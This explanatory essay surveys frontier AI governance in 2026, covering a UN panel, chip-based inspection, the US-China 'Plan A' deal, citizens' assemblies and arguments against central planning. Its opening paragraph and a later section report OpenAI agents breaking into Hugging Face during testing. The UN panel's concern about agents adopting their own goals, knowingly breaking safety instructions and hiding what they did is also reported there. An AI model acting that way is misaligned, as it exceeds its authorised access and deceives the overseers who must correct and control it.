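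The panel's first brief on a single subject, published on 21 September, dealt with the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

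The AI panel does not need the UN to approve its findings, whereas governments review the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line before publication. The AI panel can therefore work faster and write more bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore reports they had no part in wording. The panel's reports must not prescribe policy, so it can describe a danger but cannot tell anyone to stop a training run. It also cannot cover military AI, which excludes questions like the one that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

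Governments discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Companies, academics and civil society groups also take part, as UN News (2026) explained before the meeting. The dialogue cannot make rules that bind anyone. Its second meeting will be in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*.

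The Security Council has much more formal power. Under the UN Charter, it can impose sanctions that every member state must apply. But the United States and China are permanent members, and either can veto a resolution. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that AI changes faster than diplomats can agree. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, notes that the council has debated AI repeatedly and issued statements.

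The speakers at the council's session on 23 September included Altman, Amodei and a co-founder of Hugging Face. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted common standards for measuring capability and risk. France called for an international framework. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. As long as the United States holds that position, the council cannot regulate frontier AI.

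### Inspectors with control over chips

An inspection agency needs a way to make countries cooperate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, check that companies and data centres met them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a second agreement, members would export large numbers of the best AI chips only to countries that complied with the agency's standards. A country could not evade this for long by stockpiling chips, because they soon become outdated. The companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of countries could run the scheme. It would affect fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips.

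Critics of the comparison with nuclear inspection say that AI is software, which has no physical form to inspect. Belfield answers that this is true of a finished model but not of training, which takes costly equipment and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within about 1,500 km of the sender.

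The proposal assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would weaken his case, and much of the recent progress seems to have come from greater efficiency. He also expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. Such an agency might stop Japan or Britain from undercutting American rules, but it could not reassure American officials about China, the rival that worries them most.

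Companies may resist inspectors too. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose trade secrets. AI developers have more to lose, because anyone who stole a model's weights would have the whole product.

### A project that several countries share

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies train frontier models together. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best.

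| What a project should be | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: widely accepted as fair, with broadly shared benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: no use before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: no race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: little risk of provoking a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse, for example to seize power | 2 | 3 | 1 |
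| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and feasibility deserves more weight than the other criteria because the project can deliver its other benefits only if it starts. Its score for peacefulness is also open to doubt, since an alliance that pooled its best laboratories while denying China chips might alarm Beijing more than an American project would.

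Belfield thinks that changes as profound as those AI may bring could require democratic consent. Several elected governments can provide more of that consent than one company can, which makes the project more legitimate than a company, but the countries he lists as possible members contain only about one in seven of the world's people. He rules out a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because frontier AI has far more military and security uses than the physics at CERN, which makes it much harder for adversaries to share. He adds that the risk of espionage is very high.

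### How Plan A would work

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario built around a deal between Washington and Beijing that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which the United States and China would agree first, and every other country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing.

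The deal works by counting AI chips, as the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Few companies design these chips and few factories make them, so the two governments could order them to supply only licensed customers. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres, which are hard to hide. The project estimates they would find 98.5% of the chips. Owners would move these to licensed sites, where the other country's auditors could check that the monitoring equipment was working and that nobody had tampered with it. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to get ready. It would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

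Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would still train models at these sites, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use AIs at that level to work on alignment. In the scenario, they go further around 2040, once they are very sure that the AIs are fully aligned.

If the deal broke down, either country could destroy the computing power the other had built under it. Each might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Or America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other country could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

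A country that cheated might still hide the last 1.5% of its chips. A training run that would occupy its entire stock for three months would take nearly 17 years on those chips alone. The project estimates that a covert programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their successors. These times depend heavily on algorithms. If better methods doubled what each chip could do every year, and the country could adopt them immediately, the training run would take less than four years. Plan A makes this problem worse in one respect, because a covert programme could read the research that companies would have to share so that others could spot dangerous methods.

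The scenario offers much less on how the two countries would settle a disagreement. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American ones want to ban it. The US president phones Xi, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if America accepts one too. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to replace such contests with a procedure. The critic also doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous enough to justify destroying a rival's data centres.

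One of the plan's authors replied that even unstructured bargaining would be better than the present situation if everyone could see the research, and that the group would welcome a better procedure. The first point is plausible, but a government deciding whether to give its rival the power to switch off a large part of its economy would surely want to know what had to happen before anyone used that power.

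### Who would get a seat

In June 2026 Amodei proposed starting with a smaller group, a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share chips and chip-making technology, and keep both from adversaries. Universal membership would be a long-term aspiration. This is a practical start because allies who already share intelligence can more easily share test results, and a coalition with the best chips has something to offer new members. At the Security Council, Amodei also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

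Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a closed group would do badly on verification and legitimacy. It would have the least access to the places it trusted least, and it would expect outsiders to obey rules they had not helped to write. Ryan points out that the nuclear inspection system was designed for rivals as well as allies.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to any "us-versus-them clique" in technology and accused certain major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He called AI a shared asset that should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. China has its own reasons to make this argument, since it wants other countries to use its models and Amodei's coalition would keep it from buying the best chips.

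Poorer countries have grounds to object to almost every plan. Ryan notes that Amodei's essay mentions them only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might hand out, even though their weak health systems and poorly defended networks leave them badly exposed to AI-assisted attacks. Plan A treats them little better, since Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in exchange for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

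Ryan wants the most exposed states to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. This follows from the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which is also an argument for a global citizens' assembly. But a role in setting standards would not be enough without expertise. The UN panel found that most countries, including some rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) adds that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot build, inspect or adapt.

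For now, a deal between the United States and China could restrain most frontier development without other countries' agreement, because the two have about nine tenths of the computing power of the largest machines. The case for wide membership in an international body is therefore mostly about fairness, though wide membership would matter more in practice if dangerous models became cheap enough to train elsewhere.

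### The precedent of 1946

States have tried to put a dangerous new technology under international control before. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mine onwards. It would be able to send inspectors into any country, and no permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

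The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls, and it refused to give up its veto. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition blocked it from going further. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's plan failed partly because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while America still had the bomb. Plan A avoids this problem by having both countries open their data centres at the same time, without handing them over to a world authority.

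But the Soviet refusal casts doubt on another part of Plan A. Plan A expects China to accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. The Soviet Union was further behind in 1946 and chose to catch up. China also may not believe it is behind. The critic of Plan A puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries and industrial robots. The plan's author conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but replied that America would then have more.

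Less ambitious nuclear agreements succeeded later. The IAEA began work in 1957, and countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Most states kept their own reactors and accepted inspectors. Belfield notes that 92% of the UN's members now belong to the agency, although its model inspection agreement dates only from the early 1970s. By the time the agency began work, three countries already had nuclear weapons. If Pachocki is right that a burst of AI progress could come as soon as 2027, an AI agency that took eleven years to set up would come far too late.

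### Whether states would agree

The day before the Security Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A different president might be more willing to accept international control, but would face some of the same difficulties. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Each side would also have to trust the monitoring equipment and trust the other's inspectors not to spy.

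Even Plan A gives its proposed deal only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, according to Friedman, and about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years if it does. Together, those figures imply only about a 2% to 8% chance that the deal is made and is still in good order a decade later. A plan with those odds may still be worth pursuing if the alternatives are dangerous enough, but no government should rely on it.

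Supporters reply that countries can begin with much less. The AI Futures Project now thinks it may be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad later. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

The United States and China have taken small steps toward cooperating on AI. In May 2026 their leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records. Before the September summit, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Just after the summit, Trump ruled out cooperating with China on AI, but such a system would not require either country to slow down or share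 its technology.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* expects a patchwork of arrangements to emerge over at least one to two years. These could include contacts between technical experts and narrow measures on cybersecurity and biological misuse, but would cover loss of control only in the most optimistic scenario. Such arrangements could make an accident less likely to turn into a conflict, but they would not set a pace or a ceiling for AI development.

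### World government and surveillance

Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". The objection has some force against Baruch's plan, under which a world authority would have run an industry, but less against an inspection treaty. Inspectors have checked chemical weapons sites since 1997 without governing any of the countries they visit, and Plan A would leave each state in charge of its own companies.

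A more serious worry is that governments could use the monitoring equipment to spy on their own citizens. The critic of Plan A points out that, if most work comes to depend on AI, anyone who can read what passes through the data centres can watch almost everything. The plan would guarantee private, unrecorded use of computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. It would allow up to 100 billion chips' worth, a million times as much, without that protection. It also has elaborate penalties for a country that leaves the deal but nothing similar for a government that breaks its promise of privacy.

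The author who replied accepted that the two governments could adopt the deal and drop the privacy rules. He argued that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about its training and use. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without its ban on new open-weight models. Negotiators could therefore remove much of the objection by writing those changes into the first draft.

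## The view that ordinary citizens should decide

Under a deal like Plan A, two rival governments would write the terms and police each other, and almost everyone else would have to accept the result. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed involving a third party, a *citizens' assembly* of ordinary people chosen by lottery. Its members would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

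### A witness for both sides

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, describe a race among American companies inside a race between the United States and China. Companies and officials resist binding rules at home by arguing that a slowdown would let China win, so ending the race between countries would remove the best excuse for the race between companies. They treat both races as assurance games, in which each side would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same.

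In such a game, each side needs proof from a source it trusts that the others are keeping their pace. Embedded evaluators could gather the evidence, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so their findings would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Both sides might believe a worldwide assembly because no company or government would appoint its members.

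The members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would have to rely on the evaluators for the facts and then judge whether the evidence was good enough. A trusted witness would also help only if the two countries are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why a poll is not enough

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. According to the Los Angeles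 Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, the president's main concern.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites two other polls. In a poll for the Wall Street Journal, 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

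These results are good evidence that the public would accept a slower pace, but they don't show which pace it wants. Someone who objects to a data centre next door might favour the Wall Street Journal's pause and have no view on training runs. The results also don't show how long people would wait, or whether they would still wait if China carried on. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) describes polls as only broad indicators of what people would think of particular proposals.

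In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The ban that Sanders and Casar want from Congress, by contrast, would be permanent. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of the public agreed, because it counts only people who cared enough to sign.

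The statement makes public consent a condition for lifting the ban but doesn't specify how to tell whether the public has consented. A poll would record first reactions, but supporters of assemblies want a *considered judgement*, the view people reach after studying the evidence and arguing with others who disagree. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast might change their mind after learning how a delay could affect medical research, or become more worried after hearing from the evaluators.

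### How the lottery works

The organisers of most assemblies invite a large number of people at random, then draw the members by lot from those who volunteer. They usually reserve seats for different groups in proportion to their share of the population, which makes the result a *stratified sample*. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes this approach for an American assembly planned by the political scientist Baobao Zhang.

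Suppose a country wants an assembly of 20. The organisers send out 2,000 invitations and 100 people volunteer.

| Group | Share of adults | Seats | Volunteers | A volunteer's chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, under 40 | 30% | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| City, 40 or over | 40% | 8 | 50 | 16% |
| Countryside, under 40 | 10% | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Countryside, 40 or over | 20% | 4 | 22 | 18% |

If the organisers drew 20 names from all 100 volunteers, older city people would get 10 seats on average and young country people would get 0.8. Reserving seats for each group corrects this. Real assemblies use more traits, and the combinations soon outnumber the seats. Five age groups, two sexes, ten regions and three levels of education make 300 combinations. Organisers therefore use software that gets the proportions roughly right for each trait separately, so an assembly may have enough young people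 and enough graduates but no young graduate from the north.

Members of a population have, at best, an equal chance of being invited to an assembly. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Why focus on deliberative processes?* says they have an equal chance of being selected, but in the example, 95% of the people invited did not volunteer, and the volunteers' chances of selection ranged from 16% to 50%. Payment and childcare bring in people who could not otherwise attend, but people who distrust the exercise will still stay away. Organisers can partly correct for this by also reserving seats by opinion. If they did so using AP-NORC's figures, an American assembly of 100 would have about 64 members who began by thinking AI was moving too fast and 8 who thought it too slow.

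A small assembly also gives only a rough measure of public opinion. The margin of error for a random sample of *n* people is about 98/√*n* percentage points, or nearly 10 points for 100 people, so a vote of 55 to 45 would be weak evidence of what the whole country would decide. A two-thirds majority would be stronger evidence. If the country would split evenly after the same discussion, 100 people drawn at random would produce 67 votes for a given side less than once in 2,000 draws. The true chance is higher because members influence one another, and one persuasive speaker can move many votes.

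A worldwide lottery is harder to organise, but a climate assembly held one in 2021. Organisers picked 100 points on a world map, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local groups near those points found candidates, and a second lottery selected the members. If seats follow population, an assembly of 100 has about 18 people from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. The US government would probably object to Americans having 4% of the votes on an industry their country leads. Chinese members might also fear punishment for voting against their government's wishes, and a secret ballot would only partly protect them. These problems are the weakest part of the case for the assembly as a witness, because the US and Chinese governments are the two that must find it credible.

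### From the first meeting to a decision

National citizens' assemblies tend to have between 99 and 150 members, who meet over several weekends. Members first hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, and can question them. They then discuss the subject in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure the quieter members get a turn, and finally draft recommendations and vote on them. Members are usually paid for their time, and they have no donors to please and don't have to seek re-election.

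Doing this properly in every country would take years. In the August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore therefore suggests three stages, each slower and more thorough than the last.

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into an interim text within months, with the results for each region kept visible.
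2. People from around the world discuss that text with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a final global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. The UN would convene it.

Landemore admits that the users of a few chatbots may not represent humanity and that the models would bring their own values. The Economist compared 25 models with people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. Landemore suggests having several models draft the text in dialogue, so that there is a record of their disagreements. But a few companies would still control the models, so the first stage would lack the independence from companies that the September proposal depends on.

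The questions in the August plan are mainly about what AI is for. An assembly on the pace of AI would need narrower questions, such as how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable, or how much smarter than people AI should become, a question Altman and Brockman left to "society". It might also want different speeds for different uses. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records Tang saying on Japanese television that safe tools such as translation should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for AI that nobody understands should go to safer work.

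An assembly that meets for several weekends cannot respond to an escaped AI agent. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that it could decide in advance how far officials may go in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. If an assembly had set such limits before June 2026, Lutnick might have known whether the public would accept a secret order, and for how many days.

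Landemore expects the final text to be non-binding, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Countries or companies that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for chips. Those penalties could hurt, but they would have the least effect on the United States, which has the most computing power and, with its allies, controls the best chips.

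### What became of earlier recommendations

In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for recombinant DNA, a new way of splicing genes from one species into another. The city gave the question to a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, they supported the research with safeguards much like the ones scientists had recommended, according to the Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). The city made the safeguards law, and the Observer credits these clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge, though having Harvard and MIT there must have helped. The board is good evidence that laypeople can handle a frightening technical subject, but weaker evidence for choosing them by lottery, because a city official picked the members.

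Ireland has the best-known example of a successful citizens' assembly chosen by lottery. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge met, and 64% of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason. The following year, 66.4% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. But in March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality. An assembly therefore can't guarantee public support for the amendments politicians draft from its proposals. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so voters who rejected the amendments didn't necessarily disagree with its members.

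In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate change after President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter". He then rejected some, and parliament weakened others. The citizens gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had respected their proposals. Canada's assemblies on democratic expression recommended a digital regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. The government later put versions of both into a bill, which died in January 2025.

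Taiwan's record is especially relevant because Tang helped build it. In 2015 about 900 people used an online tool called Polis to discuss Uber. They could post opinions and vote on other people's but could not reply, which kept arguments from becoming personal. The software displayed the statements that opposing camps both supported. For example, 95% agreed that the government should use the dispute to improve the taxi industry. Uber and the transport ministry made concessions at a broadcast meeting, but the settlement did not last. *조롱만 하는 SNS?*, an article in the South Korean outlet Pressian, reports that a 2016 law raised fines on Uber's drivers and the company then left Taiwan for a while.

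A second Taiwanese exercise chose participants by lottery and dealt directly with AI. In March 2024 the digital ministry, which Tang then led, texted 200,000 random phone numbers and convened 447 people online to discuss scam advertisements, many of which used AI to fake celebrities. By July, parliament had passed a law requiring platforms to verify who paid for advertisements. That is fast enough to be useful even though AI develops quickly. But Tang's ministry wanted an answer and could draft a bill, and few people defended the advertisers. An assembly that asked the American and Chinese governments to slow AI development would not have the support of a ministry like Tang's.

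### Public input into a model's principles

Companies have tried asking the public a different question, how their models should behave. Anthropic trains Claude with a *constitution*, a written list of principles. In one stage of training, a model compares possible answers in pairs, chooses the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and learns from those choices.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles for an AI, again using Polis. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with wide support into a constitution, roughly half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They trained one model on each constitution. The two models scored about equally on language and math tests, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed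 less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, such as age and disability.

This shows that a company can turn public opinion into training instructions without making the model less capable, but not that the public would choose a good pace for AI development. Anthropic also kept the final say. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from Claude and a few outside experts. Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week in 2025, so it could have consulted far more people.

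Other companies have run similar trials. In 2023, OpenAI chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of gathering public input. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality at a forum run by Meta. Meta later held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. These forums show that people can deliberate online across borders and languages, but each company chose a subject that did not threaten its plans for growth.

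Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving the public more power through a council of 100 Americans, chosen by lottery for two-year terms. After three months of briefings, the council would choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore all three, but it would lose federal contracts that required one of them. The government could apply the same method to the pace of development, for instance by buying only from developers that kept to a speed limit chosen by the council. This arrangement would be far easier to set up than a global assembly, but it would bind only companies that wanted the contracts.

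### Who would steer the assembly

Few members of a citizens' assembly would understand how to train a model. That matters less if they decide how much risk to accept and leave the tests to specialists, as a jury leaves lab work to a forensic scientist. But the two tasks are hard to separate because experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and members could not choose how fast development should go without deciding which experts to believe. Legislators have the same difficulty and usually have less time to study the question.

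Whoever chooses the question and the speakers can strongly influence the answer. The French assembly had to say how to cut emissions by at least 40%, not whether to. An assembly asked how to develop superintelligence safely might likewise have no way to recommend against developing it. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the briefings, and the members could select constitutions but not write one. Organisers can reduce this influence by letting members call their own witnesses and rewrite the question, and by having people on opposing sides jointly approve the briefing material. These measures fail if the organisers can ignore the members' requests.

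Austin complains that nobody elected Altman to decide which dangers the world should accept. Members of an assembly chosen by lottery would not be elected either, and voters could not remove them. Supporters reply that a lottery gives people a fairer chance of power than elections, which favour the rich and well connected. Whether a fair chance amounts to a mandate depends on what one thinks gives a democracy its authority. A referendum on the assembly's proposal would largely meet the objection within one country, but no one has a way to hold one worldwide.

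Low trust in politicians supports this view less than it seems to. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. But in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who wants the public more involved, cites a survey in which Americans preferred independent experts to the government and the industry. People may want new decision-makers without wanting them to be randomly chosen citizens.

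Companies could also use an assembly to make their own decisions look democratic. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies, but the result counted only if 30% of them took part, which by 2012 meant about 300 million people. That December fewer than 700,000 voted, 88% against the company's proposals, and Facebook abolished the votes anyway. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers a framework for judging efforts to make AI democratic, which could help outsiders spot such cases. A simpler test is whether a company promises, before an assembly decides, to act on the decision even if it would rather not. No frontier developer has yet promised to postpone a training run if a citizens' assembly asks it to.

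Campaigners are seeking a commitment from the UN instead. The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance, and in July it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue. A place in the Dialogue would at least let citizens put their views to governments.

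## Whether anyone has to choose a path at all

The companies, governments and campaigners who want to decide the course of frontier AI assume that somebody should. Nobody chose a single course for electricity or the car, and some critics see no more reason to choose one for AI. The two sides disagree partly because "choosing a path" can mean four things.

### Destination, limits, pace and procedure

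| What people choose | The question it answers | An example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A destination | What is AI development for, and where should it end? | AI that does most work better than people | The route |
| Limits | What may nobody do? | No model above an agreed level of risk | Everything short of the limit |
| A pace | How fast may developers go? | A 60 to 90 day wait before a new model helps build its successor | Where development ends |
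| A procedure | Who decides, and how can others object? | A regulator whose rulings a court can review | What the regulator decides |

People can agree on limits, a pace or a procedure without agreeing on a destination. Suppose Ana wants superintelligence by 2050 and her brother Ben wants nobody ever to build it. Both could support a ban on models that help people make viruses. They could also support a 90-day wait, Ana because it gives researchers time to find faults and Ben because it postpones what he fears. And they could accept the same regulator, since each hopes to persuade it. Legal scholars use the term "incompletely theorized" for agreements like these, in which people settle what to do without settling why.

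A limit can still rule out a destination. If the regulator banned superintelligence permanently, Ben would get everything he wanted and Ana would get nothing. Limits leave the destination open only if they are temporary or forbid things that almost nobody wants, such as a new plague.

Some people would settle only how decisions about AI are made. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, compares the task to writing a constitution, which sets out how to resolve disputes without naming a goal. He would have the government license several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified companies would gain protection from some lawsuits over what customers do with their models, and the bodies would compete to find better ways of checking developers. Developers could stay out, so the scheme could not stop a company determined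 to race.

The goal that developers mention most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term creates an illusion of consensus. OpenAI has publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but in an agreement with Microsoft it reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could pass the profit test by automating a few very lucrative jobs. People who support "AGI" may therefore want quite different futures.

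They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead. This is a good argument against a single shared goal, but they accept that collective action on a problem like climate change may need strong consensus, so their objection doesn't rule out common limits. It does affect how legislators word those limits, because "superintelligence" is about as hard to define in a ban as in a plan to build it.

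### What a planner cannot know

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), makes the classic argument against central planning. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is running late. It is scattered among millions of people, and officials lose most of it when they summarize it as statistics. Prices let people coordinate anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know why.

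Much knowledge about AI is scattered among the people who use it. A hospital pharmacist may notice that a model misreads one ward's abbreviations, and a translator may know which clients will tolerate a machine's mistakes. No ministry could collect all of this knowledge in time to decide what AI should be used for.

The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. Hayek conceded that a well-chosen group of experts may hold the best scientific knowledge, and whether a model deceives its monitors is a scientific question. Prices also carry little information about harm that nobody pays for. A manufacturer pays more for tin when it is scarce, but a developer pays nothing extra for exposing strangers to a small chance of disaster.

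Hayek also warned against handing the planning to an organised industry. He called this monopoly, and described it as a halfway house that few people like when they see it. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could become something like a monopoly if its members also used it to agree on the pace of development.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar argument to AI safety in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society as earlier technologies did, gradually and through institutions that people control. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email filter that sees thousands of messages has a better chance of doing so. They would therefore put most defences where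 people use AI, and aim for *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

They oppose *nonproliferation*, which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also think accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen, which gives governments a reason to be careful. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

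The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to trust a system with important tasks only after it had proved reliable in minor ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any customer had the model, so caution among customers could not have prevented the break-in. However, Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

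### Many centres of decision

*Polycentric governance* is rule by several partly independent decision-making bodies, with none in charge of all the others. In the United States, for example, cities, states and the federal government all regulate pollution. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) argued that the world should not wait for one global agreement on emissions, because negotiators had failed for decades to reach one and cities and companies could find out what worked in the meantime.

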